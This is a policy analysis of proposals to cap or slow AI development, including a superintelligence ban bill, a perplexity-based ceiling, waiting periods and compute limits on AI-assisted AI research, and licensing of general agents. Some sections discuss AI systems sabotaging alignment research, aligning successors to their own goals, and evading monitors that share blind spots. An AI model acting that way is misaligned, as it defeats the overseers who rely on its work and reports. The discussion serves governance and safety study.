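The bill's definition of superintelligence has changed. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Brockman said on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, that GPT-6 Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human across the board. If he was right, the earlier wording could have outlawed a model that OpenAI released that day.

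The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September with a press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that described AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Under that wording, AI that only equals humans would be legal unless another part of the ban covered it. It is unclear from the release whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, and it could take years of development to get from one level to the other.

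The second half of the definition covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It would apply to a system that was dangerous in a few fields and mediocre in the rest. But nobody can test for this ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or manipulating people.

The bill also sets a lower ceiling, which may matter more in practice. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar also wants to stop AI that can develop new AI in place of humans. Read strictly, these rules might already ban today's best models. Almost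 any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a swindler, so the regulator would have to decide how much deception counts.

Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill combines its permanent ban with a temporary pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. GPT-6 Astra was probably trained with more than 100 times that many. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI and the department's approval before each public release.

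Meeting this condition for ending the pause would be little evidence of safety. A president who opposed the law could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. The ban on superintelligence would remain in either case, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, the "corporate death penalty".

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

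The October 2025 statement had a similar aim but allowed for the ban to be lifted. Someone who thinks the lack of an alignment method is the only problem has little reason to make the ban permanent, but a permanent ban makes more sense for those who, like Mowshowitz, doubt that humans could keep control of a superintelligence even with such a method.

### OpenAI's moving limit

Altman and Brockman share part of Mowshowitz's doubt. They write that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their limit would therefore still be needed after researchers had solved alignment. The limit could rise as people became more confident in safety techniques, or as human abilities grew.

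In a post about the essay, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He expects monitoring and alignment to constrain progress before the question of how much smarter than people AI should be comes up. Diario TI notes that the essay doesn't say where the first limit would lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

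On 22 November, Pachocki had published a more concrete version of the first limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit to staying below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specified milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the chain-of-thought monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This condition is easier to meet than an alignment plan, since a monitor only has to reveal that a model intends harm. Developers could then pass the first limit with better warning of misalignment but without a way to prevent it.

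### Measuring ability with a composite index

All four proposals depend on someone determining how capable a system is. The AI Futures Project suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

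1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model four units above that difficulty should score 98%, and one six units above it 99.8%. A few faulty questions could hide the difference between them, so an old benchmark is of little use for measuring the newest models, and the index has to rely on a small number of very hard tests.

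The scale also has no mark for human ability. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, but these scores are only relative to other models. A government that wanted a ceiling at the level of top experts would have to give the same tests to top experts in every field. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a ceiling set five points too high would allow about four more months of progress at that rate.

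A single index also hides uneven ability. Suppose one model scores 70 in each of ten fields, and another scores 95 in five of them, including AI research and hacking, but 45 in the other five. Both average 70, but the second is far more dangerous. The bill's phrase "most domains" has the same weakness. If officials recognised 100 domains, a system could exceed humans in 49 of them without meeting the first half of the definition.

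A regulator could instead limit a model's ability in its strongest field, but this would block useful narrow AI, since software already outperforms humans at many single tasks. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring mainly risky abilities, such as automated AI research, and keeping some benchmarks private so that companies can't prepare models for them. This is probably the best use of an index, though the ceiling would then limit a few dangerous abilities rather than intelligence in general.

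### Measuring ability with perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers give the model a text it hasn't seen in training and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*).

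Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) explains that a model that always narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, or a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki gives approximate log-perplexities for several OpenAI models. The other figures in this table follow from them, assuming natural logarithms.

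| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model used on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
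| The next range he expects to matter | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

Perplexity has advantages as a measure for a ceiling. Developers can predict it fairly well from smaller training runs and watch it fall during a large one, so they could stop before crossing a limit. It also reflects both better algorithms and more chips, whereas a compute cap doesn't account for better algorithms.

Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which perplexity. Pachocki expects transformative ones between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be or whether OpenAI tests for them today. A perplexity ceiling at 0.70 would give developers an agreed place to stop, but it would still be a guess about where the danger starts, because nobody can identify the dangerous step beforehand.

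Perplexity also gives no direct way to set a limit "relative to people". Language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token years ago, so no useful perplexity value corresponds to human intelligence.

Pachocki himself raises four difficulties, including that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that developers use different training data and test sets, which makes their results hard to compare. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the way a model divides text into tokens also matters. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If the first divides the text into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second uses 900 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.89, which makes it look not much better than GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of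 characters instead of tokens would fix this, but a company whose training data resembled the test text would still have an advantage.

OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't normally check. Head Topics reports one comparison between companies, in which Microsoft's MAI-2 Base got a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can therefore be compared when companies cooperate, but a company trying to stay under a legal limit would have less reason to cooperate and could make its model look worse.

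Pachocki's third difficulty is that text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above zero. Nobody knows this minimum. If it were 0.60, lowering log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the remaining avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, only 13%. Improvements in perplexity of the same size would bring larger gains in intelligence near the minimum, so they could become more dangerous as models improved.

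### Ability that appears after the measurement

The fourth difficulty is that perplexity measures only pre-training. A model can do much more if it reasons at length before answering, but its perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A ceiling just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed most of that progress.

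Pachocki describes prompting and post-training as ways to draw out abilities that pre-training has already created. GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning step by step, and researchers later trained models to do it well, so a tester in 2023 would have underestimated what the same pre-training could support.

The same problem affects benchmark scores, because better prompts or tools such as a web browser can raise them after a model has passed inspection. A regulator could test the model with the best available tools, leave a margin for future ones and repeat the tests as methods improved. The clause on easy modification in the sponsors' earlier summary would also help, because it covers abilities that someone could readily add. But once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy, even if tests years later show that the model can exceed the ceiling.

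### Why human level is not a safe place to stop

Human-level AI could be more dangerous than a human. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system that had just reached expert level in its weakest field would be far beyond experts in others. It would also combine the expertise of many professions, which no person can do.

Software can also be copied, and it can work faster than people. An employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a computer can run for 8,760, so one AI worker running continuously at human speed could do the work of 4.4 employees. At ten times human speed, 100,000 copies would do the work of 4.4 million employees. The speed and number of copies here are invented, though Amodei's figure for the number of copies is in the millions.

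The effect on science would be smaller, because researchers have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips. Planning a cyberattack or manipulating many people at once depends less on experiments. If the original AI has a hidden flaw, every copy has it too, so they may all fail in the same situation. Human organisations are safer in this respect because their members differ and can report one another.

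Like a training cap, a ceiling on a model's ability does not limit the number of copies. Each copy might remain below the best experts while the group could disempower humanity, which the bill forbids. A regulator would therefore need to test groups of cooperating copies as well as single models, and probably limit how many could run together.

Expert-level AI could also help people break through the ceiling. Pachocki expects that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, much as it suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics. If this happened during a pause, the accumulated new methods might let a single large training run go far past the limit. Keeping AI at expert level for years therefore requires strict control over what the systems work on.

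### Using expert-level AI to solve alignment

Supporters of Plan A answer that these powers are also the reason to stop at expert level. An AI doing research at ten times human speed could do 50 years of thinking during the five-year pause, and many copies could work in parallel. The AI Futures Project, like Calero, therefore considers time at this stage more valuable than time gained earlier.

The plan's alignment work has several stages, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

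1. Developers build controls in which independently trained AI systems monitor one another, while teams of testers keep attacking the defences.
2. They use better data, redesigned training and tools for examining a model's internal workings to make expert-level AI that is genuinely honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation.
3. They set vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
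4. With the results, they develop systems that people can understand more reliably or even prove safe.

The second stage assumes that people can already align AI as capable as top human experts, at least well enough to trust most of its work. This is less demanding than having a plan to align superintelligence, because human experts can still follow some of what the systems do. But it still requires part of an alignment method that people don't yet have. Scher and colleagues make the same objection to automated alignment research.

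Some research tasks require more trust in the AI than others. If an AI reports a flaw in a safety method, researchers can try to reproduce it, but they can't safely build a superintelligence to test an AI's claim that a new training method would keep one honest. An AI with aims of its own could do the first kind of task properly and sabotage the second. The AI Futures Project warns that sufficiently capable systems could align the next model to themselves. The alignment research would then appear to have succeeded, and the governments might end the pause by approving a superintelligence that served the wrong goals.

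Monitoring by other AI systems reduces this risk only if the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of attempts at sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of attempts. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss slightly more than 5%. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot could not bring that below 5%. Systems trained separately may still share blind spots, since developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text.

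Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is solvable but doesn't expect people to solve it in time. Pachocki thinks AI will contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pre-training as much as possible. Both views support holding capability down while the research continues. If the expert-level systems turned out to be untrustworthy, Plan A would allow the pause to continue, but people would have to do more of the work themselves or with weaker models. The pause might then have to last much longer than five years.

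## Slowing the use of AI to build better AI

A capability ceiling does not limit how fast developers approach it. If AI systems do more and more of the research, progress could be so fast that people have only weeks to examine each model before the next one arrives. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore restrict how companies use AI, or the chips that run it, to build better AI.

### The feedback loop

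When a company uses its own models for research, progress goes round in a loop:

1. The company finishes training a model and gives it to its researchers.
2. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests ideas, so the researchers get more done.
3. They find better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use their chips.
4. The company trains a new model with these improvements.
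5. The new model is more useful for research, and the company returns to step 1.

Using AI to build better AI leads to runaway progress only if each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. Any number of rounds would then fit into two years. But if ideas get harder to find as fast as the researchers get better at finding them, every round takes six months and progress stays steady.

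Companies have used AI for parts of AI development for years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes some mundane examples from Amodei, such as using a model to write code that filters training data. The other extreme is what Amodei calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and he wants a rule that draws a line somewhere between the two.

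The most detailed outside evidence on using AI to build better AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers still ran the process and used AI mainly as an assistant.

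METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. The size of the speed-up is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the work properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redactions were needed to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was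 hard to tell by how much.

The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The results of Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. A regulator who wanted to slow the use of AI to build better AI would therefore need to see the company's unreleased models.

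### Where each measure acts

Some measures restrict which AI models researchers may use. Others restrict the computing power available for experiments, for running AI systems that do research, and for training.

| Measure | Part of the loop it restricts | What the company may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model for capability research | Continue that research with the previous model |
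| Nine-month rule | Use of any model younger than nine months for AI research | Use older models, and sell the new ones |
| Cap or tax on research computing power | Experiments, AI researchers and training | Use its other chips to serve customers |
| At least 70% of computing power for outside customers | The same, by leaving less for them | Divide the other 30% as it likes |
| At least 25% for published safety research | The same | Use the rest for customers or capability research |
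| Later start to pre-training | Training of the next model | Continue research and improve existing models |

The AI Futures Project suggests combining the two minimum shares, which would leave 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. It proposes the nine-month rule as an alternative. Auditors with extensive access to the company would enforce either one.

In its view, the shares should apply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. It calls this milestone Automated Coder and defines it as the point when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before then, but they all support trying milder versions now, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%, because companies and auditors will need practice.

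### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, and a qualified agency could later lengthen it substantially. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The National reported that the delay would also give researchers more time to test the model and improve security.

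Anthropic's own waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each model that advances the frontier. It covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately. According to The Straits Times, Amodei calls it an experiment and a first small step, and says the delay could grow. The company's other measure, a delay of at least six weeks to its next pre-training run, interrupts a different part of the loop, since researchers can still use Anthropic's best models in the meantime.

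Häggström finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach a system it can no longer stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. The policy would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. This estimate is generous, as he intends, because research actually continues during the waits.

### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days of progress

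During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra progress they would have made with the new one.

Suppose researchers work at speed *s*₀ with the old model and at a higher speed *s*₁ with the new one. If the company has to wait *w* days before using the new model, the next model arrives later by

*w* × (1 − *s*₀/*s*₁) days.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | Delay per model, 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
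| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

If each of Häggström's six generations doubled the speed of research, the 14-day rule would gain 42 days in total, half of his figure.

The formula assumes that the company takes longer than the waiting period to build each model. If the loop got faster than that, the company would finish a new model before it was allowed to use the last one, and its researchers would be working with a model several generations behind the newest. A waiting period therefore has little effect until the loop is fast.

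How much capability a delay holds back also depends on how fast progress is at the time. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 60-day delay holds back 2.3 points. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would hold back 23 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A short delay at that stage could matter a great deal if people used it well.

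### What the models predict

Lifland has estimated the delays with the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of how AI automates its own development. It uses two milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and so automates it completely, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

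| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
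| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The six-week delay does so little because research continues during it. When Anthropic starts the run in January, it can use any better methods its researchers found since November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. He still considers the 14-day rule more valuable if Anthropic keeps it in force while AI research speeds up, partly because it gives the company practice.

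Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would gain far less time than the "extra year or two" he wrote about in September. The proposed law allows an agency to extend the wait, and a much longer wait would gain more time, but legislators would have to rely on the agency to use that power.

### How much depends on a single model

Gould and Bostock's results broadly agree with Lifland's, but they aren't an independent check, since both come from the AI Futures Model. Lifland describes his figures as medians across wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the 60- to 90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a US law could hardly take effect within weeks of his essay.

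The model's creators originally calibrated it with METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how many times faster software engineers work with AI, subtract one, and project that number's growth. If engineers worked twice as fast with AI, the number would be 1. If it then doubled every six months, it would reach 8 after 18 months, and engineers would work nine times as fast. A small error in the doubling time would greatly change the estimated date of the milestone.

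Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier in November, after METR's report. He thinks it somewhat less likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. An earlier date needn't change the length of a modelled delay much, but it leaves less time to pass the law, and a waiting period can't slow any rounds of AI improving AI that have already happened.

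Estimates of the delay depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic improvements depend on computing power for experiments, not on how good the researchers' AI assistants are. If that were right, a waiting period would not delay progress at all, but a limit on research computing power could delay it by years.

### Development with a tenth of the computing power

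A modified version of the AI Futures Model estimates how much progress would slow if a company had to cut all its research computing power to a tenth. Research computing power here covers experiments, automated researchers and frontier training runs. The median estimate is that progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The model measures capability as *E*, the total computing power a company has spent on training, with each operation weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time. *E* grows by *T* × *S* each year, where *T* is the computing power the company now spends on training per year and *S* is the current efficiency. Cutting *T* to a tenth therefore makes progress ten times slower at first. The pace then partly recovers, because the company keeps its existing AI models and goes on finding better algorithms, which get more out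 of each remaining chip.

How far it recovers depends on two quantities. A tenfold cut in computing power divides research effort by 10^*α*, where *α* is 1 if research depends entirely on computing power and lower if it doesn't. And each tenfold gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain 10^*β* times as hard to find. Once the pace has settled, progress is slower by a factor of

10^((*α* + *β*)/(1 + *β*)).

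With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.8, values chosen here for illustration, the factor is 6.0. If ideas don't get harder to find (*β* = 0), the factor is 4.0, the same as the fall in research effort. If they get harder to find extremely quickly, it approaches 10.

The comparison holds computing power constant both after the cut and without one. An unrestricted company would keep adding chips, so the real gap could be wider. The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. A company that had to train a new design from scratch with a tenth of its chips would lose more time than the model predicts. A cut made two years before the Automated Coder milestone slows progress slightly less, by a factor of about five.

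### Shares, rising caps and taxes

A company that spent half its computing power on capability research would face a tenfold cut if the law allowed only 5%. The AI Futures Project expects some of the published safety research to make models more capable too. It counts this as another 5%, which would make the cut fivefold.

Limiting research to a share of a company's chips doesn't keep its computing power down, however. If the company triples its chips every year, 5% of them will equal the original half after about two years, so the cut is a one-time setback. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last.

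Calero prefers an absolute limit on the computing power a company may use for research. He would let the limit rise over time, at a rate the government could change as evidence came in. If a company's computing power tripled each year and the limit rose by 50%, the share it could use for research would halve every year. Progress would continue, but the government could slow it further without passing a new law or ordering a stop.

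Below the cap, Calero would impose a progressive tax, so that each additional unit of research computing power cost more than the last. The tax would deal with harms that grow gradually, such as social changes that people need time to adapt to, and the cap with dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI. Calero would also limit individual training runs, in case a company found a way round the tax and the cap.

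A tax lets a company continue its most valuable experiments and drop the rest, without the government having to decide which are which. But nobody can predict how much research a tax would prevent. A company that expected enormous profits from fully automating AI research might pay the tax and continue, which is a good reason not to rely on a tax alone when the danger is catastrophic.

### Time at low and at high capability

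The AI Futures Project found that most of the time gained from minimum shares comes at relatively low levels of capability. For example, suppose that, at full speed, a company would take 12 months to get halfway from automated coding to superintelligence and only three months to get the rest of the way, because the loop keeps getting faster. If a cut in computing power made both halves six times slower, it would add 60 months to the first and 15 to the second. Four-fifths of the extra time would come before the midpoint, when the models are less dangerous but also less useful for alignment research.

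The nine-month rule has a larger effect later in the loop, because a nine-month-old model might be nearly as good a research assistant as the newest one today but could be far out of date by then. The AI Futures Project finds that, compared with the minimum shares, the rule allows faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability. Amodei's waiting period works the same way, but with a much shorter lag.

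Making researchers use old models has two other advantages. A new model might try to sabotage AI research or give its successor its own goals, and the rule delays its chance to do so. The public would also probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them for AI research, which would reverse today's usual order.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run limit on risk would add the extra time at a better point than either measure, because the limit could be tightened as development became more dangerous. One advantage of spending more time at low capability is that, if a company's security is poor, thieves who break in during that period steal a less capable model.

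### The argument that the loop is weak

Some people doubt that automating AI research will speed it up much. Fist and Khan of IFP accept that AI is getting better at the separate tasks. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. But Fist and Khan also list reasons why progress might continue only at its present rate. Researchers may run out of chips for experiments or find that each advance takes more effort than the last. They may also lack data, or find that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't help with messier work.

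A similar argument concerns the parts of research that AI doesn't speed up. In an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Faster coding can then raise output only up to a limit. If coding takes half of researchers' time, making it instantaneous would at most double their output.

Anthropic's own figures suggest such a limit. Employees who use its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's models have been improving only about twice as fast as before. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast. The employees may be exaggerating, and the two figures don't cover the same period.

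The loop could still grow stronger despite these arguments. A bottleneck can disappear once AI learns to do that part of the work too, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take that finding largely on trust.

If AI speeds up AI research only slightly, as sceptics expect, making researchers wait before using each new model would delay progress very little. Suppose each new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast as the previous one did. A 60-day wait would then delay each generation by about five days. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that sceptics will accept a rule on which models researchers may use.

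Sceptics would lose much more from limits on computing power. If research depends almost entirely on chips, *α* in the formula is close to 1 and a tenfold cut makes progress nearly ten times slower. The same happens if ideas quickly get harder to find. So a cut in computing power slows progress most when a runaway acceleration is least likely. If the sceptics are right, it would postpone new medicines and other benefits to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway.

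Minimum shares would recover some of this loss by using more chips to serve customers, but wider use of existing AI can't replace advances that need a more capable model.

A government unsure how much AI speeds up its own development could begin with a waiting period and prepare a cap on research computing power, initially set too high to restrict research. This would limit the harm if sceptics were right that the effect is weak, and the government could lower the cap if they were wrong, provided it noticed in time.

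### Who decides what counts as AI research

A waiting period requires somebody to decide whether a particular use of a model improves future models. Writing code for a training run plainly does, but the answer is less obvious when a model summarises scientific papers for a researcher, repairs software used by the whole company, or reduces the cost of answering customers. Lorica asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, and Amodei's outline doesn't define it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such uses after some trial and error.

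Auditors would probably need AI to help them go through the enormous number of conversations and programs. The AI Futures Project points out that an auditor can erase an AI system's memory after an inspection, which would protect the company's secrets better than sending in a person who might later work for a rival.

A law would also need to cover three ways a company could exploit the definition of a new model. The company could improve a model through many small updates, none of which made it "significantly" more capable. It could use an unfinished version during training, before the waiting period began. Or it could distil the new model into an older, permitted one.

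Auditors can check computing power more objectively, by measuring how many chips each kind of work uses, and the AI Futures Project thinks this also makes favouritism easier to catch. But a minimum share for customers has its own loopholes. A company could sell access to an outside firm that uses the model to produce training data and sells the data back, or it could train its next model on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything kept from customer use. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were sufficiently harsh.

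### Telling safety work from capability work

Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait, which makes sense if the wait is meant to let safety catch up. But the same research often advances both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and a better research assistant. If Anthropic classifies its own work, it has an incentive to label borderline projects as safety research. The outside evaluators Amodei says the company has begun working with might notice mislabeled projects, but they would still have to decide how to classify work that serves both purposes.

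Ending the exemption would close this loophole, but safety researchers would then have to wait for the best model along with everyone else, so the rule would slow the work it was meant to allow time for. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy for companies to exploit.

Its requirement to publish safety research avoids some of these judgements, because auditors would only check whether the company had published the work. Auditors would still have to judge exceptions. A company could keep some code secret, such as code that revealed the design of its models, and ask auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would make sure the company published any advance in capabilities.

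If the company had to publish everything, it might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to stop rivals copying them. The researchers would then study systems less like the ones that worry them. The AI Futures Project isn't sure what the right balance is. It would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it to about 25% once the published work seemed to be improving safety more than capabilities.

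## Allowing narrow AI while barring general agents

Slowdowns and compute caps affect a model that designs medicines as much as one that runs a company's computers. A rule based on the type of AI would let the first keep improving while restricting the second. The modern version of this idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who in 2019 described advanced AI as a collection of separate services, such as translation or chip design, that each do one bounded task. Together, the services could be as capable as a superintelligence without any of them having goals in the wider world.

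### Breadth, ability and autonomy

An AI can be powerful in three ways. Its breadth is the range of tasks it can do, including tasks its developers never trained it for. Its ability is how well it does them, and its autonomy is how many steps it can carry out without supervision. A chess program, for example, has great ability but almost no breadth.

Aguirre defines a strong form of each property in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. He counts ability as strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, at a broad range of tasks. Autonomy is strong if the system can do long or complex real-world tasks without much oversight, or if someone could easily enable it to.

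| System | Breadth | Ability | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| A chatbot at expert level | Strong | Strong | Weak, unless it is easy to turn into an agent |
| A driverless car | Weak | Depends on how well it drives | Strong |
| A coding agent that works alone for hours | Strong | Strong | Strong |

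Aguirre himself uses AlphaFold, GPT-4 and driverless cars as examples. The other rows apply his definitions.

A coding agent that only writes software can still be general, because software can do almost anything a computer can do, and the model that writes it can usually discuss law or chemistry as well. If a company called such an agent narrow, an inspector would have to ignore that label and examine the model.

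Chatbots are harder to classify because a company can run its chatbot and its agent on the same model and change only the software around it. The model would then count as autonomous under Aguirre's definition even when it was only answering questions.

### Licences and liability

Aguirre's rules get stricter with each strong property a system has. A developer could freely train a system with only one, but might need a safety case before releasing it, depending on the risk. For a system with two, the developer would have to register the training, then submit a safety case and independent audits.

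With all three, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety and security plan before training began. To release the system, the developer would need a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stayed below an authorised level. The system would also have to resist malicious use, have a kill switch that nobody could remove, and be aligned with human values.

Aguirre's proposal would require a licence for highly capable general agents and ban outright only those that also exceed its compute limits. But nobody can yet show that such an agent is aligned with human values, so, as with other safety cases, the effect in practice would depend on how strict the licensing authority was.

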